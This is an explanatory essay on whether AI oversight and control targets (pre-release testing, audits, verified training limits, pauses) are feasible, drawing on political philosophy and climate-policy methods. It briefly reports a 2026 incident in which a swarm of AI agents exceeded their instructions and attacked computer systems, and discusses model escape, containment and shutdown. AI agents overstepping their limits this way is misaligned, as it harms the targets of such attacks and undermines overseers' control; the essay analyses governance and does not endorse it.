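# Whether AI governance targets for oversight and control can be achieved with available means

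## What do proposals for overseeing and controlling AI aim to achieve, and with what means?

AI governance is the effort to shape how people build and use artificial intelligence through laws, treaties, company policies, technical standards and the institutions that apply them. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists proposals for temporary and permanent pauses on development, licensing regimes, safety practices inside laboratories, controls on the inputs that AI needs, new national institutions and new international agreements. Many of these concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most of the proposals aim to ensure that people can notice when an AI system goes wrong and act before the damage is serious. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about how far this can be achieved.

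A governance target is an outcome that a rule, treaty or commitment is meant to achieve. An instrument is a method chosen to achieve it, such as a test or an inspection. The available means are the techniques, institutions and political support that exist now or that people could develop before the target's deadline.

A proposal's means can be carried out in full without achieving its aim. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework for overseeing frontier models. Its main measure is a compulsory evaluation of each model by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A dangerous model could therefore reach the public even if every test took place as planned. The institute concluded that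 the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every release.

### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "oversight" from "control", terms that policy documents often use interchangeably. It starts from older writing on company boards, which defines control as the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight as watching what others do. In the paper's scheme, the people and mechanisms that run a system exercise control before or during its operation. Oversight either happens afterwards or takes place at the level of management and policy.

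Manheim and Homewood give a car's fuel injection as an example of control. It works too fast for any person to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance and the mechanism enforces them. Their example of oversight is a bank that discovers a fraudulent payment the next day and reverses it. An anomaly detector that alerts a human operator is also oversight, but the alert does nothing until the operator intervenes, and that intervention is control. They conclude that oversight can prevent a failure only when it is combined with some form of control. Oversight without control can still be worth having, since it can expose a fault, support a claim for damages or give a company reason to be more careful next time.

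Whether a person oversees a system or is part of its control depends on what counts as the system. A human inspector at the end of an automated production line is an outside overseer if "the system" means the machinery, but part of its control if it means the whole factory. Manheim and Homewood accept that managers have to choose where to draw this boundary. They ask managers to document the choice and argue that the arrangement is good enough for the risk in question, which takes more than saying there is a "human in the loop".

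Here, oversight means watching and reviewing an AI system or its developer to find and correct problems, and control means the power to prevent, change or stop what an AI system does. In Manheim and Homewood's scheme, a regulator's order to withdraw a model counts as oversight. The order takes effect only when someone with control over the model carries it out. Verification is narrower than either oversight or control, and means using evidence to check that a party keeps a rule it has accepted, rather than trusting it to do so.

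### Training, inference, compute and chips

Current AI models consist mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers through training, which means repeatedly running data through the model, measuring how far its outputs fall short, and adjusting the numbers slightly. The first and most expensive stage is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text and acquires its basic abilities. In post-training, the developer refines the model's behaviour, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Inference means running the finished model on a question or task.

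Both activities use compute, or processing power. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. AI chips carry out enormous numbers of these operations in parallel, and developers link thousands of chips together in data centres.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have placed duties on developers of models that took a total of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about 116 days. Training on that scale takes a great deal of hardware, electricity and money, which is why so many proposals try to govern AI through its compute.

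But compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a September 2024 model that gives better answers when it has more computing time to work through a question. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the California threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Compute has also become harder to count. Pretraining once took roughly 99 per cent of the training budget, but by 2025 industry observers put the share of post-training at 10 to 20 per cent. Developers also have to decide whether to count failed runs, or the compute used to produce artificial training data.

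It also matters for control that chips are physical objects that sit in buildings, while the models trained on them are files. Anyone who holds such a file can copy it in seconds and send it across the world (Koonin, 2026, *Regulating AI Development*).

### The main targets

The European Union's AI Act is the standard example of a requirement that a person be able to intervene while an AI system is in use. Designers must build in a way to interrupt or override the system, and the organisation using it must assign someone who has the training, time and authority to do so. Oversight succeeds if this person notices a failure and changes the outcome in time to prevent harm. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes human oversight is effective without offering evidence, and leaves standards bodies to work out what would make it meaningful.

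Other proposals act earlier, by requiring proof of safety before release. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. As Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called for compulsory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. This approach needs the developer to produce evidence, often as a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use), someone else to examine it, and a public authority with the power to refuse release. The target is met if no model is released with risks that nobody has examined or that the authority finds unacceptable. US policy stopped well short of this. Koonin notes that an executive order issued the same month set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with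 federal evaluators and expressly said that it should not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

Containment and shutdown are tasks for the developer and whoever operates the computers. Containment has to prevent both theft of the model and escape by the model. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters of machines to make the weights harder to steal, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A sandbox, a closed computing environment with restricted connections, is supposed to prevent escape. If containment fails, or the model misbehaves inside it, the fallback is shutdown, which succeeds only if the operators know that something is wrong and can find and stop every running copy. Manheim and Homewood list the ability to recognise a loss of control among the conditions for this kind of human control.

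Independent audits aim to provide information about AI that doesn't depend on the developer's word. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. The following month, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would give government the central role, with examiners who check both that a developer follows its own safety framework and that the framework is adequate. The second check is needed because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. To succeed, an audit must find real breaches and reach someone with the authority to act on them. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution doubted that the industry's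 current promises go that far. She told the Associated Press that such auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish their commitments, as reported in Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

Verified limits on training need states as well as companies. The essay *Keep the Future Human* sketches one version, in which the United States and China would each decide not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They would then conclude an agreement with strong verification and enforcement, so that each could be sure the other was not secretly going ahead. The limits would have to be hard and as unambiguous as possible. Governments would set them, and developers and data-centre operators would probably have to supply much of the evidence of compliance. To succeed, the parties would have to stay within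 the limits and be able to confirm that the others did, so a treaty could fail even if everyone obeyed it. The California bill, by contrast, would have let developers exceed its threshold of 10^26 FLOP but imposed extra duties on those that did.

A slowdown or pause aims to change the speed of AI development. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes a conditional form, in which developers would pause when a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. A company can take such steps alone, but an industry-wide slowdown also requires action by its rivals and probably by their governments. Slowing development is easily confused with delaying release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to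 Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on compute or research methods, which slow the growth of capabilities, from longer testing before public release, which does not slow that growth inside the laboratory. A slowdown is also meant to give safety work more time, and it achieves little if that time isn't used.

### Rules on use and rules on development

Some of these targets concern the use of AI systems, in hiring, lending, medicine or policing, and others concern their development, meaning the research and training that produce more capable systems. The phrase "regulating AI" tends to hide this distinction. Koonin, a fellow at the Hoover Institution, considers rules on use feasible and already under way, and rules on development much harder to achieve. He complains that advocates use the apparent feasibility of use rules to make development rules seem more credible.

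The complaint has force because a national regulator can oversee a bank that scores loan applications, which has an address, a supervisor and customers who can appeal, but has much less control over frontier development. On Koonin's account, that development happens in many countries, draws on published knowledge and uses chips that anyone can buy, so no single state can determine which capabilities exist in the world. A country might therefore enforce its rules on lending software perfectly without learning whether it could restrain a training run abroad.

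Evidence that people oversee the use of AI poorly also doesn't show that its development can't be controlled. If tired doctors overlook a diagnostic system's errors, that is evidence about attention and workload, not about whether inspectors could detect a forbidden training run. Development is in one respect easier to oversee, because fewer parties are involved. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten firms at the frontier in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems, whereas AI has millions of users. Koonin's example of a determined developer with a credit card and a cloud account applies to quite capable models, but not to the most advanced ones. He also grants that domestic oversight can make developers within a country's borders more transparent and accountable. His strongest claim is about global development and should not be applied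 to a rule that binds a handful of domestic companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on use can also burden developers indirectly, by making customers reluctant to adopt their products. Pre-release testing examines a model after training and before public use. UA.News reports that Amodei, in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants companies to start checks earlier, by assessing risks before each new training run and before using a model internally.

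### The dispute in 2026

In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, went beyond its instructions and attacked computer systems. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* lists the attack among Amodei's reasons for changing his position. In September, Amodei (2026) called on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow capability growth so that safety work could keep up, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. President Donald Trump resisted, and reactions from policymakers elsewhere varied, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Even supporters of a slowdown doubted that the means were ready. An open letter from 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stated that the world does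 not yet have the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that a slowdown was possible "in theory" but "highly unrealistic" given the cooperation it would require between companies and governments.

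## What does it mean to call a governance target feasible?

Wachter's doubt about a slowdown could mean that governments and companies would fail if they tried one, or that they won't try. People use the word "infeasible" for both. Political philosophers have tried to give the word a more exact meaning.

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, define feasibility as a reasonable probability of success conditional on trying. An action can be possible but not feasible. Nothing in logic or physics prevents a person with no medical training from completing a brain operation, but it isn't feasible for them because they would almost certainly fail if they tried. An action can also be feasible but unlikely. A father who would rather read the paper in bed than watch his daughter's hockey game will almost certainly miss it, but going is feasible because he would get there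 if he tried.

The definition gives no figure for "reasonable". A verified limit on training is feasible for two governments under this definition if an attempt to agree on and enforce one would have a reasonable chance of success, whether or not they want to make that attempt.

### Hard and soft constraints

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), propose two tests of feasibility, which Hamlin quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017). An outcome fails the binary test if a hard constraint, a limit that no effort can remove, rules it out. Under the scalar test, one outcome is more feasible than another if an agent who tries to achieve it is more likely to succeed, given the soft constraints, which make success less likely but can change.

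In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith (2012) expresses both tests in symbols. Let O be an outcome, A an action open to some agent, and P(O | A) the probability of O given A.

- Binary: O is feasible if and only if there is some A for which P(O | A) > 0.
- Scalar: the feasibility of O equals P(O | the best A).

The "best" action is the one most likely to produce the outcome. For example, the feasibility of breaking a window depends on how likely it is to break if someone throws a brick at it, not if someone stares at it.

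Her soft constraints include the economy, institutions, culture and other people's motivation. Some of her hard constraints are timeless, such as the laws of logic and physics, but others hold only for a while, such as the most money or labour a builder could raise for a project. A shortage can therefore be a hard or soft constraint depending on the deadline. A country with too few trained inspectors may have no way to fix the shortage before a rule takes effect next month, but five years may be long enough to train more.

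Lawford-Smith relies mainly on the scalar test, because even an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance passes the binary test. She thinks a goal with low feasibility can be worth pursuing if achieving it would be good enough, but a goal with no chance of success never is.

She also separates feasibility from effort. A husband who could stage his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage might need all his time and money to do it, but it would still be feasible. Betting all one's money on black at a casino takes no effort, but the bet loses slightly more than half the time. Feasibility is also separate from political consequences. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, considers US legislators who vote for health reform against the wishes of their voters and donors. They may well lose their seats, but the vote remains feasible for them.

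Silva's paper defends the two tests against several critics, including David Wiens. Wiens rejects the line between hard and soft constraints because money, institutions and motivation also have hard limits, and whatever people spend on one goal they can't spend on another. Silva answers that some economic and institutional limits are hard and others soft, so examples of one kind don't show that the other doesn't exist. Silva adds that the resources that matter are those of the agent pursuing the goal, not those of the whole world. Someone who wonders whether they can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday needn't check that they could also cook every other dish they like.

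The reply preserves the distinction, but competing goals are a bigger problem in AI governance than in baking. An agent may be able to take each of several actions but not all of them, an issue Hamlin calls co-feasibility. For example, a testing centre with enough staff for two thorough evaluations at a time might be able to examine any one of five new models, but not all five before their release dates. Silva allows a second stage of assessment to determine which goals fit together, but only for deciding what to do all things considered. A legislature that imposes several AI duties at once is making that kind of decision, so it needs the second stage.

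### Feasible now and feasible later

Lawford-Smith separates what an agent can do now from what the agent could become able to do. A person who speaks no Portuguese can't speak it today, but can enrol in a class and speak it later. Hamlin makes a related distinction about knowledge. Space flight was infeasible in the early twentieth century relative to what people then knew, although no law of nature ruled it out. Some methods for checking AI training may also be infeasible only relative to what people know now.

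Wiens objects that if a series of steps leads to an outcome, the outcome is already feasible by a long route. Silva replies with the example of same-sex marriage, which 12.6 per cent of Americans supported in 1988 and 54.9 per cent in 2014. Part of the change came from younger generations replacing older ones, and in Silva's view legalisation was not highly feasible in the 1980s by any route. Much of this disagreement disappears if each claim includes a start date for the effort and a date for the result. "Feasible for campaigners in 1988 to achieve by 1990" and "feasible for campaigners in 1988 to achieve by 2015" are different claims, and only the second depends on how opinion changed in between.

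Critics also doubt that anyone can judge feasibility far ahead. Silva agrees when the period is several centuries, but not when it is a few decades, and points to "sunrise" laws, which legislators pass now but which take effect many years later, when opponents have less to lose. An AI law could similarly set a limit well above anything that developers have yet trained. But Silva's cases rely on fairly steady trends, whereas AI may change a great deal even before the shorter deadlines in AI governance.

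### A worked example

Suppose two states consider a joint pause on training frontier models, which has a 0.6 probability of succeeding if both try and fails if either holds back. Suppose also that the chance that both try is 0.05. The overall chance of a pause is then 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, or 3 per cent. If the two states are treated together as the agent, the pause is fairly feasible by Brennan and Southwood's definition, but very unlikely.

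An engineer who works on inspection methods might cite the 0.6 and call the pause feasible, while a diplomat might cite the 0.03 and call it infeasible. They could agree on every number and still disagree about feasibility, because they are answering different questions. They would also look for different evidence. A failed summit would give the diplomat a reason to lower the estimate, but it would be weak evidence about whether inspections would work. Better inspections might raise the 0.6 to 0.9, which would increase the overall chance only from 0.03 to 0.045. A political change that raised the 0.05 to 0.5 would increase it to 0.3.

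Neither figure measures what one state could achieve by trying. Suppose State A tries with probability 0.5 and, if it does, State B joins with probability 0.1. The probability that both try is still 0.05, but once A tries, the chance of a pause is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

| Question | Calculation | Chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| What if both states try? | 0.6 | 60% |
| What if State A tries? | 0.1 × 0.6 | 6% |
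| Will it happen? | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 | 3% |

On Lawford-Smith's account, the figure for State A is 6 per cent, because she counts other agents' motivation as a constraint but not the agent's own. In her example, Kim Jong-un could easily lift North Korea's restrictions on emigration, so lifting them is highly feasible for him. Taking in North Korean immigrants is not very feasible for Australia, because he would have to lift the restrictions first and is unlikely to do so.

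Brennan and Southwood warn that "we" can shift to a different group partway through an argument. A campaigner who tells State A's government that "we can pause", meaning both states, is citing their joint 60 per cent chance of success, although State A's own chance is 6 per cent.

### Whether groups and states can try

Lawford-Smith counts organised groups as agents, but not loose collections of people. A fruit-pickers' union can pick a vineyard because, unlike a crowd of strangers, it has a way of deciding what its members will do. For the same reason, she does not call global carbon neutrality feasible, though it is possible, because it depends on many countries that no common decision-maker controls. Two rival states with no joint body resemble the strangers more than the union, so on her view the 60 per cent applies to an agent that does not yet exist.

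In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood considers this too restrictive. Many of the most important questions in politics are about whether divided people could become a group that acts together. Restating such a question as claims about individuals also loses something, because each member may be able to do their part even if it is doubtful that they can work together. The "both try" condition in the example leaves out this difficulty. Two governments could both want a pause, negotiate in good faith and still deadlock over inspections. Zofia Stemplowska's *Feasibility* (2016) similarly concludes that some collective demands that seem feasible are not.

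Southwood suggests that an outcome may be feasible without being feasible for any particular agent. Democracy might develop gradually in Equatorial Guinea even if nobody there could install it. Similarly, a habit of restraint might spread among AI developers even if no one could impose it. But a law or treaty assigns duties to someone, so its drafters still need to know who could perform them.

Even a single state is hard to treat as one person. If a president signs an agreement that the legislature then refuses to fund, it is unclear whether the state has tried. It is clearer to say that the president tried and the legislature's refusal was a soft constraint on the president.

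### What people hold fixed

Whether a target is feasible also depends on which facts a speaker treats as fixed. Someone who holds fixed today's chips, inspectors and relations between the US and China may conclude that a verified training limit is out of reach. Someone who holds only the chips fixed may conclude that it is within reach, and both could be right. A claim that a target is infeasible is therefore incomplete until the speaker says which facts they are holding fixed, and for how long. Which facts to hold fixed depends on the decision. An official advising a minister next month has to take the present legislature as given, but a foundation planning ten years of research doesn't.

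Philosophers also disagree about what judgements of feasibility are for. In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood argues that their only purpose is to identify actions worth deliberating about. He rejects the main existing accounts, including the kind of probability account he once proposed with Brennan, because he thinks they don't explain this purpose. In *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, Carey (2025) accepts this use but observes that people also use feasibility to allocate blame, make predictions and compare options. Carey's view fits policy work better. A government choosing between a licensing scheme and a treaty has already decided that both are worth discussing, but it still needs to know which is more likely to succeed.

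### "Ought implies can"

Arguments about feasibility often rest on the principle that "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Brennan and Southwood defend a version in which an agent ought to do something only if it is feasible for that agent in the circumstances. On this view, a regulator that cannot test every model before release has no duty to do so.

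Under this principle, a regulator that cannot meet a target may still have a duty to do something less ambitious. Brennan and Southwood give the example of a guest who carelessly misses the only flight to a friend's wedding. The guest can no longer attend but may still have a duty to call and apologise. Likewise, the regulator may still have a duty to test the most dangerous models, or to tell the public which ones it has not examined. The principle also doesn't imply that the regulator ought to refrain from trying to meet the target, or that every feasible action is a duty.

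A harder case arises when agents cause their own inability. In Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's example, Adams promises to meet Brown at six but goes to a five o'clock film, 65 minutes away from the meeting place. If "ought" implies "can", Adams escapes the duty to meet Brown by going to the cinema. Sinnott-Armstrong abandons the principle for this reason. Brennan and Southwood keep it for actions but give feasibility less weight for attitudes such as blame. Carey traces the blame back to the earlier moment when Adams could still have kept the promise. On either of these last two views, a developer that publishes a model's weights and later learns that the model is dangerous has no duty to recall every copy, because it cannot, but people can still hold it responsible for the release.

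### Unwillingness and inability

David Estlund considers an action feasible for people if they would tend to succeed if they tried and did not give up. His best-known example, which Carey quotes, is dancing like a chicken in front of one's boss, which is easy even though almost nobody will ever do it. Estlund adds that the same is true of some things that morality may require. Refusal alone cannot show that people are unable to act, because it does not change what would happen if they tried. It also does not release them from a duty, since people could then escape an obligation by being stubborn enough.

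A company might say it cannot pause because its rivals will carry on. It can still delay its own training, as Anthropic did, even if it cannot slow the whole industry alone. Estlund's argument therefore defeats the company's excuse if the target is a pause at that company, but if the target is slower progress across the industry, its rivals' unwillingness to pause limits what the company can achieve.

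Southwood's *The feasibility issue* tests the argument at its weakest point with a case in which the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he cannot bring himself to try to save a drowning person. On the conditional account, the rescue is feasible because Phelps would succeed if he tried, and many people find that wrong. Estlund allows an exception for rare, pathological failures of motivation, but Silva doubts that political philosophy often needs one. Silva argues that even most heroin addicts can find the motivation to stop without clinical help, so a voter or an official can surely try to act differently.

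*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects more broadly that assuming people try hides whatever prevents them from trying. In politics, the obstacle is seldom a psychological one such as a phobia. A minister may decline to propose a limit on training because her colleagues would block it. She is still able to propose it, but their resistance lowers her chance of success and should count in any estimate of what she can achieve. Assuming that "the state" tries therefore hides many obstacles that become visible when one asks what a particular person within it can achieve.

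The condition that people "not give up" is more problematic for long-lasting targets. Lawford-Smith requires an outcome to be reasonably stable before it counts as feasible. A ten-year pause might have to survive several elections, and the government that starts it cannot ensure that its successors will continue it. Assuming that the state doesn't give up therefore ignores one of the main ways the pause could fail.

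Silva also criticises one of Lawford-Smith's reasons for ignoring an agent's own motivation, which is that she doesn't want to let agents "off the moral hook". Silva argues that a wish to assign blame cannot determine what is feasible. Silva ignores motivation too, but because of a definition of ability, which says that a person is able to do something if they would do it if they tried. This definition is the better basis for policy, because an estimate of feasibility loses its value as evidence if it depends on whom the estimator wants to blame.

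### How a belief in infeasibility can come true

Southwood lists several ways people wrongly judge a proposal infeasible. They may do so because it is unlikely or because they think it is wrong. They may also confuse it with a narrower proposal, as when someone dismisses a carbon-neutral economy because achieving one without higher petrol prices is infeasible. Dismissing an AI pause because a pause that leaves company revenues untouched is infeasible would be the same mistake.

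Such mistakes matter because people tend not to consider what they believe is infeasible. If officials assume that nobody can verify a limit on training, they have little reason to fund verification research or train inspectors. When the deadline comes, the means are missing and the belief looks correct. The shortage was a soft constraint when officials made the judgement, but it has become a hard one for that deadline.

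Beliefs about other parties can have the same effect. Lawford-Smith describes someone who expects a partner not to contribute to a joint project and so plans to do without them, which leaves the partner with nothing to contribute to. Something similar could happen to the two states in the invented example. Suppose that each wants a pause if the other joins, but will try only if it puts the chance of the other trying at one half or more. With the same inspectors, technology and aims, whether they try then depends on these estimates. If both put the chance at 0.1, neither tries, and each takes this as confirmation of its low estimate. If both put it at 0.9, both try, and the pause succeeds with probability 0.6.

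Optimism about a target helps only under certain conditions. It cannot make a mathematically impossible target achievable. If State B would prefer to race ahead while State A stops, convincing B that A will pause gives B no reason to join and may tempt it to cheat. Lawford-Smith calls it foolish to rely on others to act merely because it is feasible for them, when one has no influence over them and no reason to expect that they will.

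A self-fulfilling belief is also hard to correct, because it prevents the attempts that might disprove it. If the two states never try to pause, observers learn something about their willingness but very little about whether a pause would have worked.

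## How can the feasibility of a target be estimated?

In the example of the two states, a joint attempt at a pause had a 0.6 chance of success. A real government would need a way to estimate such a probability. Climate policy researchers have argued for decades about how to do this, and several of their methods also suit AI.

In *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, Jewell and Cherp (2020) asked three questions about the goal of keeping global warming below 1.5°C. The first is what is supposed to be feasible, which turns the goal into specific actions. The second is when and where, which concerns the economic and political costs of those actions in particular places. The third is for whom, which concerns whether the people and institutions that would have to act can bear the costs. Jewell and Cherp concluded that the costs were too high for those who would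 have to act, and that this was unlikely to change in time to avoid passing 1.5°C. They also argued that other researchers concentrate on benefits and motives, and so mistake what is desirable for what is feasible.

"A pause on AI" is too vague a target to answer any of these questions about. A more specific version might be "The United States and China each prevent training runs above 10^27 FLOP on their territory from 2028 to 2032." This specifies the action, the place, the period and the two governments that would have to act.

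The answer to "for whom" also depends on who will read the assessment. *The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) treats the readers' own choices as open and other people's choices as constraints, much as Lawford-Smith does for agents. It cites a 2014 study of US carbon prices, which assumed that policymakers could set any price but that businesses and households would resist a high one. The highest price these groups would tolerate was about a hundredth of the estimated cost of the damage from emissions. The study's conclusion was that policymakers would need other measures as well, which is more useful to them than knowing only that people dislike carbon taxes.

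### The inside view: listing the barriers

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues distinguished two ways of judging a plan. One is the inside view, which means studying the plan itself, listing the obstacles and imagining how to overcome them. For the training limit, inspectors would have to find the large data centres, measure the compute used there, tell training from inference and detect hidden sites. Governments would have to pay for the inspections and punish breaches.

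Such a list shows where money or research might help, but it is a poor basis for estimating a probability. Suppose the limit needs six things to go right, each with a 0.9 chance given that the earlier ones have. The chance that all six succeed is only 0.9^6, or about 53 per cent, and it is lower still if the assessor has missed a seventh. Jewell and Cherp warn that adding detail can make the estimate worse, because a more detailed story tends to seem more probable even though it contains more ways to fail.

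The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, classifies barriers to feasibility as economic, technological, socio-cultural, institutional, geophysical or ecological. Assessors choose indicators for each type, score them, often with traffic-light colours, and combine the scores. Jewell and Cherp doubt that the scores are consistent. One IPCC team found that electric vehicles faced barriers of public acceptance and institutional capacity while solar power did not, but the team relied on experts and publications that probably defined and measured these barriers differently.

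Averaging the scores can also be misleading, because it lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, and strengths elsewhere often can't make up for political opposition. Suppose the training limit scores 5 out of 5 for technology, 5 for cost and 1 for political acceptance. The average is a fairly high 3.7, but the target has almost no chance if either legislature can veto the agreement and is almost certain to do so.

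### Technology readiness levels

Technology readiness, one of the IPCC's technological indicators, is rated on a scale. NASA, the US space agency, devised the earliest version in the 1970s to judge whether equipment was mature enough for a mission. At level 1, there is only a basic principle. At level 3, an experiment has shown that the idea can work. At level 6, a prototype has worked in conditions close to those of actual use. At level 9, the finished system has been shown to work in normal operation. Reviewers look at the tests a technology has passed and assign the highest level that the evidence supports.

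The scale is good for distinguishing a laboratory demonstration from a working product, which people easily confuse when reading about a promising paper. But a rating usually applies to a single part of a system. Suppose a device that records a chip's activity is at level 8, while the only method for checking those records across a whole data centre is at level 3. The inspection system as a whole is then no readier than level 3, and may be less ready because nobody has tried the parts together.

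The levels also don't measure how much work separates one from the next. Moving from level 3 to 4 might take a year and moving from 6 to 7 might take ten, so a rating alone can't show whether a technology will be ready by a deadline. Success in normal operation doesn't show that a device would withstand a state's attempts to cheat, unless the tests included such attempts. And a device can reach level 9 even if no government will let foreign inspectors install it. Readiness levels can therefore rule out a target whose parts are too immature, but a high level is weak evidence that the target is feasible.

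### The outside view: using past cases

Someone who takes the outside view sets the plan's details aside and asks how often similar plans have succeeded. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, whom Jewell and Cherp quote, thought the outside view much more likely than the inside view to give a realistic estimate if people applied both with equal skill. They observed that people prefer the inside view because a comparison with other cases seems crude next to a close study of the case itself.

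Jewell and Cherp try to combine the two views in what they call a feasibility space, in effect a chart of past cases on which an analyst can place a new target. They describe five steps, and a 2021 study of fossil fuels in electricity generation illustrates them.

1. Define the target. The study took the declines in coal and gas power that would be needed in each region of the world to limit warming to 1.5°C.
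2. Choose reference cases, meaning past cases similar enough to be informative. No such decline had ever happened worldwide, so the researchers used countries and regions. They left out the smallest electricity systems, as well as declines caused by war or economic collapse.
3. Measure the outcomes in a comparable way. The researchers divided each ten-year decline by the system's total electricity supply, so that they could compare large systems with small ones.
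4. Record the traits that probably affected the outcome, such as the size of the system, the growth in demand and the source of the replacement power. The researchers then marked out zones with many precedents, few precedents and none.
5. Place the target on the chart, and adjust for whatever makes it unusual.

The last step returns to the inside view. An Australian plan to replace coal with wind and solar power would need coal to decline about as fast as it did in Britain from 1988 to 1998 and again from 2007 to 2017. But Jewell and Cherp point out that Britain's decline stalled between those periods and that its electricity demand was falling during the second. The plan assumes neither a stall nor falling demand, so the British cases support it less than the matching speeds suggest.

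Critics object that past cases don't reveal which causes mattered, and that the future will differ from the past. Jewell and Cherp reply that the forces critics expect to speed up future change, such as new policies and falling costs, also operated in the past, along with the resistance that slowed it. This is a good reply to anyone who merely asserts that this time will be different, but it is less persuasive if something important has no precedent. Jewell and Cherp themselves note that forecasters did not foresee how far the cost of solar panels would fall. A target without precedents may still be feasible, but its supporters need to explain what would make it achievable.

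### A feasibility space for a limit on training

The target for AI could be the five-year limit on training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Choosing the reference cases is the hard part. Arms agreements involve rival states that fear being cheated, but few of them restrict a product that millions of customers pay for. Environmental agreements have restricted profitable chemicals, but often after manufacturers had substitutes to sell. Banking rules bind wealthy companies with a strong interest in evading them, but each government enforces those rules within its own borders. None of these cases resembles the training limit in every important respect.

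An analyst would then need to measure success, preferably by considering both how long the parties kept to the limit and an estimate of how much of the restricted activity would have taken place without the agreement. Duration alone would overrate limits that nobody wanted to exceed. The analyst might also record the number of parties, the commercial value of the activity and how easy it is to hide a breach.

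The figures in the table are invented. They illustrate a case in which an analyst has found 40 past agreements to restrict a technology and checked whether each limit held for five years.

| Reference class | Cases | Limit held | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the agreements | 40 | 12 | 30% | 17–47% |
| Five parties or fewer | 10 | 5 | 50% | 19–81% |
| Five parties or fewer, breaches easy to hide | 4 | 1 | 25% | 1–81% |

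From the same historical record, someone who thinks the small number of parties matters most will start from 50 per cent, while someone who thinks that secret training would also be easy to hide will start from 25 per cent. Classes that are more similar to the target contain fewer cases. The last class has only four, and one more success among them would double its rate from 25 to 50 per cent. The interval gives the range of underlying success rates that would fit the count reasonably well if the cases were independent.

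Jewell and Cherp accept that there is no sure method for choosing reference cases, beyond looking for similar causes and processes. Advocates can therefore pick the class that suits them. An analyst can reduce this risk by writing down the criteria before looking at the outcomes, and by reporting the results for several reasonable classes. The choice of class matters little if all of them give a low figure. When the figures range from 25 to 50 per cent, as they do here, reporting the range is more honest than reporting any single figure.

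### What past treaties achieved

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) provide a reference class for international limits. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and these covered 53 treaties.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. For environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties, Hoffman and colleagues found no significant effect in the intended direction. Some treaties were associated with harm. For instance, child labour rose among countries that had ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that repressive governments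 may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, since they face few consequences for breaking them.

For treaties outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in these other areas are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

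That is a strong conclusion from very few cases. According to Yun, in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*, two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties did. The apparent benefit of enforcement outside trade and finance therefore comes from just two treaties, both about the environment. The review contains no example of a security treaty with enforcement, which is what many advocates of a training limit want. In trade and finance, where nine of the 20 treaties had such mechanisms, the treaties worked with or without them, as Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

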